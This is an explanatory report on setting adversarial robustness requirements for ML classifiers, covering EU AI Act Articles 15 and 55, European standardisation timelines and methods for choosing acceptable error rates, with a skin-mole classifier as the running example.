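Human accuracy is another possible standard. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated it at 90.46% on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Three team members labelled the altered pictures that had fooled the leading model, and on average they gave the original label about 64% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 44.12% of these pictures. The 90.46% estimate assumes that the team members would have labelled all the other pictures correctly.

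The estimate isn't an upper limit on machine robustness, or even a measure of human robustness. The attack searched for changes that would fool the model, not these three people, so a direct attack on them might succeed more often. But a classifier might recognise tiny, blurry pictures better than people can. The three people also made mistakes on the unaltered pictures, though their accuracy on those was about 25 percentage points higher.

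Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure by another route. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For pictures as good as real ones, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{M^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $M$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ stays constant. The fitted value of $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy near 90%. Even reaching human-level robust accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors available in 2024.

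The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, and the pictures that no longer matched their original label help to explain it. But the formula describes one type of network and one training method, and the prediction assumes hundreds of millions of times more computation than was used for the leading model. A better method could have a different $E$, so the plateau can't show that 95% is impossible, though it is useful for deciding whether to spend more on current methods.

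### When a ceiling can inform a pass mark

A ceiling can rule out a required level of robustness only if it uses the same definition of error, perturbation set and counting rule as the specification. The mole specification, for example, counts only harmless moles labelled "malignant" as errors, so a classifier that always answers "harmless" would pass. No ceiling can rule out the level it requires unless the clinic also limits missed cancers.

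Suppose a clinic tests a classifier on 5,000 photographs and allows at most 100 false alarms under attack and 20 missed cancers without one. The clinic can look for malignant photographs within 2/255 of a harmless one, which is as far as the attacker can alter a photograph. If the classifier answers "malignant" for such a photograph, the attacker can cause a false alarm by altering the harmless one to match it, and if it answers "harmless", it misses a cancer. If the clinic found 150 such pairs, with no photograph in more than one, the two kinds of error would total at least 150 for any classifier. The limits allow only 120 in total, so no classifier could meet both on that test set.

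Finding enough pairs proves that the requirement is impossible, but finding none doesn't prove that it is achievable. For detailed photographs, the clinic would probably find none apart from near-duplicates. It would then learn more from testing the best existing classifiers on its own data.

Other upper limits on robustness are too far removed from the application to be useful for setting a numerical target. The 67.49% limit for CIFAR-10 depends on an estimated distribution of images of things like frogs and ships, and a formula based on VC dimension covers distributions that would not occur in a clinic. For chatbots, testers can't calculate these limits until they specify which texts an attacker may submit and the correct response to each.

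Even a sound upper bound on robust accuracy shows only what is possible. If the best achievable robust accuracy were 75% and patient safety required 98%, lowering the pass mark to 75% would not make the system safe. The clinic would have to change the system, for example by preventing anyone from editing the image file between the camera and the classifier.

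## What European law and its standards require

A company that sells the mole classifier in the European Union will have to meet legal requirements in addition to the clinic's. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need outside assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because of how people use them in areas such as education, employment or law enforcement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This duty falls on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

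### Accidents and attacks

Article 15 gives "robustness" a narrower meaning than machine-learning researchers do, and treats most of what they call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as dividing threats by their cause. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires them to be "resilient" against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Paragraph 4 therefore covers a blurred photograph of a mole, while paragraph 5 covers one to which an attacker has added noise.

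The division dates from the Commission's first draft of the Act in 2021. The 2019 ethics guidelines that the Act builds on had treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness". Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, still does, and Nolte and colleagues think this may be left over from the guidelines. Recitals aren't strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them a lot of weight.

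Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts both accidental and deliberate causes as cyber threats. The difference matters because Article 42 of the AI Act treats a system certified under the 2019 law as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues expect the two definitions to cause confusion.

They also infer from the words "as possible" that the duty is slightly stricter for accidents than for attacks, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own errors than over what strangers do. The inference rests on those two words, and no court has tested it yet. It is compatible with the usual practice of using worst-case tests for attackers and more lenient ones for accidents, because the wording concerns how much a provider must do and doesn't specify how a tester should count failures. For example, a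 system can be "as resilient as possible" to blur and still fail on some blurred photographs.

It is also unclear from the text who counts as an "unauthorised third party". Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks under cybersecurity, but the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a customer who is allowed to use it. A provider could argue that such a customer is neither unauthorised nor a third party. However, permission to use a chatbot probably doesn't include permission to defeat its safeguards.

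### Which attacks count

Paragraph 5 lists attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate: data poisoning, which corrupts training data; model poisoning, which corrupts pre-trained components; adversarial examples; and confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data. It also lists "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a vulnerability specific to AI.

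One proposed test for whether a vulnerability is specific to AI is to imagine that the provider replaces the AI model with rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. Noise that fools only a neural network meets this test, but a stolen password doesn't, because it would still work after the replacement.

The test gives an odd result when the attacker makes two inputs identical. In the earlier example with eight photographs, the attacker could darken a harmless mole until it matched a malignant one. A handwritten rule based on darkness would also fail, so under the test this would not be an AI-specific vulnerability, even though it is a clear example of the evasion that paragraph 5 lists. It would still be a system vulnerability, which the first part of that paragraph covers.

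### Systems and models

Article 15 applies to AI systems, whereas most robustness research tests models. A RobustBench score doesn't cover the other parts a system may include, such as sensors, databases, a user interface and programs that process inputs and outputs, like the one that resizes the mole photographs.

Nolte and colleagues point out that paragraph 5 mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model separately. They conclude that the provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results. By contrast, Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, argued in a 2023 report that the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole and not directly to its internal components.

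The two readings could lead to different results for a weak model in a well-protected system. Suppose the camera digitally signs every photograph, and the software rejects any file edited since. A classifier that fails at 2/255 might then be acceptable, because the attacker can no longer make such changes. On the Joint Research Centre's reading, the protected system has to pass. On the other reading, the provider would also have to assess the classifier by itself. The first reading fits the text better, since Article 15 addresses systems and requires measures at particular components only "where appropriate". In practice the provider would need to test both the system and the classifier, because someone may find a way around the signature.

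Combining test results from a system's separate parts can also mislead. A resizing program might smooth away an attacker's noise or make it more effective, and testing each part alone would not show which. Nolte and colleagues mention such interdependencies as a challenge and recommend a formal description of how to evaluate a whole system.

Paragraph 4 calls for both technical and organisational measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. A rule that two nurses must check every "malignant" result is organisational, so it is unclear whether a provider could rely on it against attackers. This matters less in practice because Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to take both kinds of measure to follow the system's instructions.

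### The choice of accuracy metric

The AI Act doesn't define accuracy, although the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to report accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider chooses the metric.

This choice also affects robustness, because researchers often measure it as the drop in accuracy between unaltered and altered inputs. Suppose a provider tests the mole classifier on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show cancers. An attacker then alters photographs so that the classifier misses 20 cancers it had found before.

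| Metric | Unaltered | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all photographs labelled correctly | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| Share of cancers found | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Both rows describe the same attack, and a provider who reported only the first would make the classifier look much more robust. Nolte and colleagues compare this risk to "fairness hacking", in which developers pick the metrics that make a system look fair, and call for research on "robustness hacking". They want standards and Commission guidelines to specify how providers should choose metrics.

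The word "consistently" raises a similar problem. One could measure the variance of robust accuracy over time, but a system that is always equally bad has zero variance. Some variation is also unavoidable, and Nolte and colleagues say the acceptable amount depends on context. A newly published attack can also suddenly lower a classifier's robust accuracy, even though the classifier has not changed.

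### How much is enough

Most of the meaning of "appropriate" comes from Articles 8 and 9. Article 8 requires the provider to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires a risk management system covering health, safety and fundamental rights. It allows the provider to balance the Act's requirements against each other, and it allows some risk to remain after all measures, as long as that risk is acceptable.

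Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't expect complex models to resist every attack. Nobody can foresee all attacks, and attackers adapt to defences. They also note that risk management is continuous, so the provider has to reconsider the appropriate level as the state of the art changes.

The state of the art can count for or against a provider. A provider that tested its defence only with old attacks would struggle to justify that choice now that researchers have broken many defences with adaptive attacks. But a regulator could hardly demand 98% robust accuracy on a task where the best known classifier reaches 74%.

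Even then, the provider may sell the 74% classifier only if the residual risk is also acceptable. The Joint Research Centre warned in its report that some AI technologies may not be ready for high-risk uses unless other parts of the system make up for their weaknesses. If the best available mole classifier failed on a quarter of photographs under attack, and those failures could seriously harm patients, the provider could not justify selling it on the grounds that every competitor's product was just as bad. The provider would have to prevent attackers from reaching the photographs or keep the product off the market.

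The Act requires numbers but leaves the provider to choose them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the consolidated text. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

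The word "probabilistic" needn't rule out worst-case criteria. For example, "At most 2% of photographs may fail under any permitted alteration" limits the share of photographs that fail, and a photograph counts as failing if even one permitted alteration succeeds.

The table sets these duties against the six fields of a robustness claim.

| Field | What the Act supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
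| System | The whole AI system | How to combine results for its parts |
| Definition of error | The intended purpose, and a duty to declare accuracy metrics | Which metric, and which reference label |
| Attacker | Unauthorised third parties, and a list of attack types | Knowledge, budget and permitted changes |
| Counting | Nothing specific | Worst case, average or a tolerated share |
| Required level | "Appropriate", with acceptable residual risk | The number |
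| Evidence | Tests against thresholds set in advance, with documentation | How strong the attacks must be |

Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness "and any other relevant performance metrics". That list doesn't mention cybersecurity, the heading that covers adversarial examples, so a benchmark for them would have to fall under the other metrics.

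### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection.

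| | Article 15(4) | Article 15(5) | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk systems | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Threat | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Attacks by unauthorised third parties | Malicious use and attacks, including theft of the model |
| Level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient" | "Adequate" protection |

"Adequate" and "appropriate" probably set the same standard, although "adequate" sounds weaker in English. Nolte and colleagues found that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the law each use a single word for both, and all the language versions have equal legal force. They also consider whether a lower standard would make sense for a general-purpose model, since it has so many uses that its provider can't foresee every threat.

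Article 55 has no equivalent of the robustness duty in Article 15(4). A provider must protect a large language model against jailbreaks, which recital 115 describes as the "circumvention of safety measures", but the Act doesn't explicitly require the model to handle noisy or unusual data. Nolte and colleagues suspect that the omission resulted from the political negotiations, because the Commission's first draft didn't cover general-purpose models. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, the system must also meet Article 15.

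Article 55 requires adversarial testing but sets no threshold for passing. A laboratory that reports an attack success rate of 8.5% has documented its test, but it can't tell from the article whether that rate is low enough.

### When the rules apply

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before that date. The regulation left the wording of Articles 8, 9, 15 and 55 unchanged. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, the date *Article 113* of the amended Act gives for the chapter on general-purpose models.

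| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 15, for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The 2028 date applies to the mole classifier if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 15 will cover a system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, a system counts as on the market from when the first unit of its type and model went on sale. A provider that lawfully sold one copy of its mole classifier in July 2028 could therefore still sell the same design in 2035 without meeting Article 15, even if attacks had improved greatly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must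 comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment also makes room for other laws to take over some of Article 15's work. Three changes matter here:

- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where sector laws, such as the one on medical devices, already give equal or better protection. It can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, including Article 15.
- Machinery moves to its own regulation, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by 2 August 2028.
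- A system that meets the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on connected products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A recital limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers.

The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards as one of its main reasons for the delay.

### How a standard becomes harmonised

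A technical standard is a voluntary document that sets out requirements or test methods in more detail than a law does. A harmonised standard has an extra legal effect. If a provider follows it, the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For the AI Act, a standard gets this status in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write it. In 2023 it sent CEN and CENELEC a request that included robustness and cybersecurity, with a deadline of 30 April 2025.
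2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it in an "enquiry".
3. The members normally hold a second, formal vote before publication.
4. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption starts then.

The standards were not ready by the deadline, so CEN and CENELEC agreed on shortcuts in October 2025. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), JTC 21 may publish a draft without the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, and small groups of already active experts may finish the texts. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call the step "exceptional and temporary".

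These committees decide much of what legislators left open, so drafting standards quickly has a drawback. A small group works faster than a large one, but outsiders have less chance to see how it defines a word like "acceptable". Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency of the process, and the European Commission had to explain how it ensures accountability when it adopts such standards.

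By July 2026 JTC 21 had published EN 18286, a quality management standard for the Act, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Quality management concerns how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't show whether a classifier withstands an attack.

A provider can comply without a harmonised standard, but it must then show for itself that its system meets the Act's requirements. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, they keep this option for a product with high-risk AI only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If none covers robustness, an outside body may have to assess the product.

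### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The most developed international standards on the subject are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that surveys methods and metrics. Part 2 covers formal methods, which include certificates. A Genorma catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, describes a project to adopt Part 2 unchanged as a European standard. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, in December 2025.

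Tamponi and colleagues call Part 1 a harmonised standard, but European adoption alone doesn't give a document that status. They also criticise it as highly generic. Part 1 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this definition sets no limits on the attacker, so no classifier could meet it.

The draft of Part 3 repeats the definition but is much more specific about procedure. At the start of a project, the developer must specify robustness objectives and metrics, and should describe the disturbances the system has to withstand and their intensity. The developer must then define thresholds and justify them in writing. Tests must cover each disturbance separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations, such as poor light with blur. If a company moves the network to hardware with less precise arithmetic, the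 developer should check that it still meets the thresholds. Once the system is in use, someone must regularly collect representative data and test again, more often where the risk is higher.

These duties are sensible, and a provider could use them to meet the Act's requirement for thresholds. However, a loophole lets a developer who sets no threshold at the start set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A developer who has already seen the classifier fail on 4% of photographs can then choose a threshold of 5%. The threshold would still be set before the final test, but it would be based on the classifier's performance rather than on the harm that failures cause. Whether the written justification prevents this depends on how critically an assessor reads it.

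The contents list of Part 3 includes a section called "Measuring adversarial robustness". The general duties rely on data sets that represent the conditions of use. They fit accidental disturbances more easily than attacks, because no data set can represent an attacker who reacts to the defence.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard most relevant to adversarial examples is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, which JTC 21 sent out for enquiry in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the public part of the draft and states that the draft is meant to support Article 15(5). According to its cover, the draft is not a European Standard and may change without notice, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

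According to its scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability, but the introduction qualifies this. Principle 4 states that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document gives no guarantees against all possible attacks. Under Principle 3, a provider may use alternative measures where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in the technical documentation.

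Principle 4 is compatible with objective criteria. A crash test has an objective pass mark, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the driver will survive every accident. Principle 3 is more of a problem because, if the provider decides what is reasonably attainable and writes the justification for doing something else, two providers with the same product could have different obligations.

The contents list has headings for several fields of a robustness claim. Clause 11, on verification and testing, includes "Attacker knowledge assumptions", "Test design and execution" and "Acceptance criteria", and clause 9 includes "Risk acceptance". The text of these clauses isn't public, so the acceptance criteria could be numbers or an instruction to the provider to choose them. The introduction says only that the draft feeds into the provider's overall risk management instead of creating a separate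 system. A companion draft from the same month, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risk management in general.

The public definitions already show some choices. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that results in "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". Both parts of this definition are narrow:

- A spammer who designs an advertisement from scratch makes no small change to anything.
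- When someone turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 and the classifier still answered "3", the behaviour was unwanted precisely because it was no different.

The draft defines model evasion more broadly, as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change to the input, so it would include the spammer. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, for which the size of the change has little meaning. A provider who tested only for "adversarial examples" as defined would miss attacks that the draft covers.

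The standard's scope covers organisational as well as technical solutions, although Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones. The broader scope would help a clinic that wants two nurses to check every result, but a standard can't change what the article requires.

### The robustness standard that has only just begun

Standards work on robustness to accidental errors has fallen behind. JTC 21 planned to cover this topic in prEN 18229, a multi-part standard on trustworthy AI, but sources differ on which part.

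| Listing | Part 2 | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia's standards institute, early to mid-2026 | Accuracy and robustness | Part 3: transparency and human oversight |
| Luxembourg, July 2026 | Transparency | Part 3: human oversight |
| Germany's standards institute, since August 2026 | Title "Accuracy and robustness", abstract on transparency | Part 4: accuracy; Part 5: robustness |

The catalogues number the parts differently, most likely because the committee split and renumbered its work during 2026. In the Serbian catalogue, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) lists accuracy and robustness together as Part 2, and ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) lists transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. By July transparency had become Part 2, and the Luxembourg list had no part on accuracy or robustness. Work on two new parts, one on accuracy and one on robustness, began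 on 4 August, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entries for Parts 4 and 5. DIN's entry for Part 2, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, seems to have kept its old title by mistake, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives "Transparency" as the title for the same abstract.

The current robustness standard is therefore Part 5, and the German listing shows no draft of it. JTC 21 has just under 16 months between the start of that project and December 2027, when Article 15 begins to apply to the uses in Annex III. Enquiry, publication and the Commission's assessment all have to fit into that time. Work on adversarial robustness is further along, with a draft already out for comment.

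### General rules, sector rules and numbers

Even a standard that arrives on time might be too general to help. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the planned accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards alone can't fulfil the Commission's request, in which it recognised the need to account for different sectors and to write specialised rules where appropriate.

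Their argument starts from three features that determine which disturbances matter:

- **The use case.** A hospital system may have to cope with a different scanner or radiation dose.
- **The data.** Noise and blur affect images, while typing errors and changes of style affect text.
- **The model.** Architectures differ in how they trade accuracy against robustness, and so do training settings.

They argue that a rule broad enough for all of these leaves providers to interpret it, and that the results will be arbitrary. They propose a layered approach instead. General standards would fix principles and terms, and standards for each domain would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A shared repository would hold benchmarks and good practices, and providers could add new methods and lessons they had learned. Because the repository could change quickly, it would also help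 address a concern they share with Nolte and colleagues, that standards go out of date faster than committees can revise them.

The case against domain standards is partly practical. JTC 21 missed its deadline with general standards alone, and domain standards would multiply the work. ETUC reports that in September 2025 the technical board overseeing the standards postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until the enquiry on the requested standards is complete. General rules also cover products that no sector committee has thought about. The Joint Research Centre's report held that compliance requires a security risk assessment of the particular system, based on its design and intended use. This offers a way to make general rules specific without writing a standard for every sector. On that view, the mole classifier's threat model comes from its own risk assessment.

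A risk assessment by the provider doesn't remove the arbitrariness that worries Tamponi and colleagues. Two makers of mole classifiers could assess the same danger and still choose different budgets, such as 1/255 and 4/255. A medical standard could require both to consider an attacker who edits the image file, and to use the same minimum budget. The repository has a similar weakness because providers benefit from adding tests that their products pass. Someone independent would have to review the entries.

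The 2026 amendment moves some way towards sector-specific rules. It obliges the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. These standards will build on the general ones, so they must come later.

Whether to set numerical limits is a related but separate dispute. A fixed limit is easy to check, and it stops a provider from choosing a threshold to suit its product. But a single limit for all high-risk systems would be arbitrary for most of them, just as 8/255 doesn't suit every photograph or every attacker. Developers may also optimise for the test if the number is published, and a new attack can make an old score meaningless. Nolte and colleagues want standards to define the required level of robustness and cybersecurity, but they leave specific thresholds to future work. Tamponi and colleagues,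 like Freiesleben and Grote, expect the tolerance to depend on the deployment.

A sector standard could settle most of this without setting the acceptable error rate. For mole classifiers, it could define the minimum attacker capabilities to test against, require adaptive attacks, state how to count failures and set a minimum test set size. Results from different providers would then be comparable, and a hospital or regulator could see which providers had set lax limits. The provider would still have to justify its 2% limit, and neither the Act nor the public parts of these drafts give a method for choosing such a figure, such as weighing proportionality or borrowing from negligence law.

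## Setting an acceptable error rate

A company that lets its mole classifier fail on 2% of photographs needs a reason for choosing 2% instead of 1% or 5%. Most of the methods that economists, engineers and lawyers use to set such a number depend on an estimate of how often something will go wrong. This is harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents, because attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed, so the number of attacks depends partly on the error rate.

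### The break-even attack frequency

Many defences make a classifier slightly worse on ordinary inputs. Suppose a defence raises the ordinary error rate by $c$ and lowers the error rate under attack by $a$, and a share $q$ of all inputs comes from attackers. Per input, the defence adds $(1-q)c$ errors and removes $qa$. It reduces the total if

$$qa>(1-q)c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{c}{c+a}$$

Gilmer and colleagues report this break-even point for adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar scores to a picture and its altered version. Attackers would have to be present at least 7.1% of the time for the defence to beat an undefended model. The figure comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which introduced the defence and reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training, so $a$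 is 27.2 percentage points. A break-even point of 7.1% then implies that $c$ is about 2.08 points.

Goodfellow, who worked on both papers, argued that developers should choose a model based on the conditions they expect it to face in use. A developer who chooses by ordinary accuracy alone assumes that attackers never appear, and one who chooses by robust accuracy alone assumes that every input is an attack. Goodfellow thought both assumptions were usually unrealistic.

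The calculation can also rule out a compromise model. Kannan and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that had better ordinary accuracy than logit pairing and better accuracy under attack than the undefended model. But its accuracy under attack was only 3.9%, and at every attack frequency either the logit-pairing model or the undefended model made fewer errors.

The break-even point is only as reliable as the measurement of $a$. A few months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported attacks on the models released with the defence. The released test code ran its attack for 20 steps by default, and running it for 100 steps made accuracy much lower. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, erasing almost all of the gain. Kannan and colleagues replied that their results came from different,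 unreleased models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) later found that the defence may provide some robustness, but much less than its developers had reported.

The table shows how the break-even point changes with the gain under attack if the loss of ordinary accuracy stays at 2.08 points.

| Gain in accuracy under attack | Attacks needed to justify the defence |
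|---|---|
| 27.2 points | 7.1% of inputs |
| 10 points | 17% |
| 5 points | 29% |
| 1 point | 68% |
| None | No frequency is enough |

Better defences have since lowered the break-even point. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the 2017 classifier by Mądry and colleagues loses 7.64 points of ordinary accuracy and gains 44.04 under attack, so it is more accurate overall than an undefended classifier if attacks exceed about 15% of inputs. The 2024 leader loses 1.10 points and gains 73.71, which puts its break-even point at about 1.5%.

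These figures weight all errors equally. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, $a$ gets ten times the weight, and the break-even point for logit pairing falls from 7.1% to about 0.8%.

The formula also assumes that attacks would be equally common for either model. Suppose attacks make up 5% of inputs. With the original figures for logit pairing, the total error rate is about 29.6% without the defence and 30.2% with it, so the developer should leave it out. But if the undefended model attracts twice as many attackers, its total error rises to about 33%, and the defence is the better choice. A developer therefore needs to estimate the attack frequency separately for each model.

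Even a correct break-even point only helps to choose between models. At 7.1%, both of these models would get nearly a third of their inputs wrong, which few buyers would accept.

### A harm budget

A harm budget starts with the amount of harm that people are willing to tolerate. Let $H$ be the tolerable number of harms per year, $N$ the expected number of attempted attacks, and $h$ the chance that a successful attack causes harm. The highest acceptable success rate is

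$$s=\frac{H}{N\,h}$$

Suppose clinics use the mole classifier on 200,000 photographs of harmless moles a year. People who profit from unnecessary surgery tamper with 2,000 of them to get a "malignant" result. A dermatologist examines each patient before surgery and catches nine out of ten false alarms, so $h$ is 0.1. If the clinics will allow tampering to cause four unnecessary operations a year, the highest acceptable error rate on tampered photographs is 4/(2,000 × 0.1), or 2%.

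The 2% limit now has a justification, but it depends on the estimates used to calculate it. The limit falls to 0.4% if the dermatologist catches only half of the false alarms, or to 0.2% if there are instead ten times as many attempts.

A more serious problem is that the specification limits the share of photographs that an attacker could get misclassified, while the budget limits the share of attempts that succeed. These shares are equal only if attackers choose photographs at random and find a harmful alteration whenever one exists. An attacker with a copy of the model can check which photographs are vulnerable and tamper only with those. At a 2% failure rate, 4,000 of the 200,000 photographs are vulnerable, so all 2,000 attempts could succeed, causing 200 unnecessary operations instead of four.

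For chatbots, the chance that a successful attempt leads to harm is often the least certain number. Suppose a developer expects ten million attempts a year to obtain instructions for a serious crime, guesses that one success in 100,000 leads to serious harm, and will tolerate one such harm every ten years. It can then let at most 0.1/(10,000,000 × 0.00001), or 0.1%, of attempts succeed. If the guess could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the limit could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%.

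A developer can't tell from a range that wide whether a model with an 8.5% success rate is safe enough to release. Better evidence about what people do with the answers would narrow the range more than another thousand test prompts would.

### Failure rates in aircraft and cars

Transport regulators have used numerical risk limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document on airliner systems, sets a lower permitted frequency for more severe failures.

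| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The strictest figure comes from dividing an overall limit on harm among its possible causes. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts with a target of at most one accident in ten million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each failure is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

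For self-driving vehicles, the EU's 2022 approval rules, available on EUR-Lex, suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. The figure comes from accident data on existing buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. It must also show that the system poses no more risk than human drivers, both overall and in each safety-relevant type of traffic situation.

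This approach provides a way to set the tolerable number of harms, which the harm budget did not. Clinics could similarly count the unnecessary operations that resulted from dermatologists' mistakes before the classifier was introduced, and require the total with the classifier to be no higher.

A limit this low is hard to verify by testing. By the $3/n$ rule for random tests, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to support the EU figure with 95% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would reach that total in a year, but a fleet exactly at the limit would cause about three deaths in that time. The aviation figure would require three billion flight hours, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

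Aircraft engineers therefore combine the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and only a failure of both in the same hour is catastrophic, the combined rate is once in ten billion hours. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely.

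If two classifiers each fail on 2% of photographs and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 0.04%. But an alteration that fools one model often fools another, and an attacker can look for alterations that fool both. If the same photographs are vulnerable in both models, both could still fail on 2%. A developer who claims that a chatbot and its safety filter compensate for each other's failures should test them together against an attacker who targets both.

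The numerical limits don't cover attacks. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events its guidance considers, and the EU rules leave cybersecurity threats to a separate analysis under UN Regulation 155. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), which examined how to certify machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars, also left cybersecurity out.

This separation makes sense because a past failure rate is a reasonable guide to how often a worn part will fail, but not to how often an attack will succeed. A worn part doesn't fail more often when someone would profit from the failure. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model made fewer than one error in 100 million random inputs.

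### Rating how hard an attack is

Vehicle security engineers rate the difficulty of an attack instead of predicting how often it will happen. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 uses four levels of attack feasibility, from "very low" to "high". Under one of its methods, the rating depends on the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attack requires, and on how much opportunity the attacker has to reach the target. Engineers then combine this rating with the severity of the possible damage to decide which risks to treat first.

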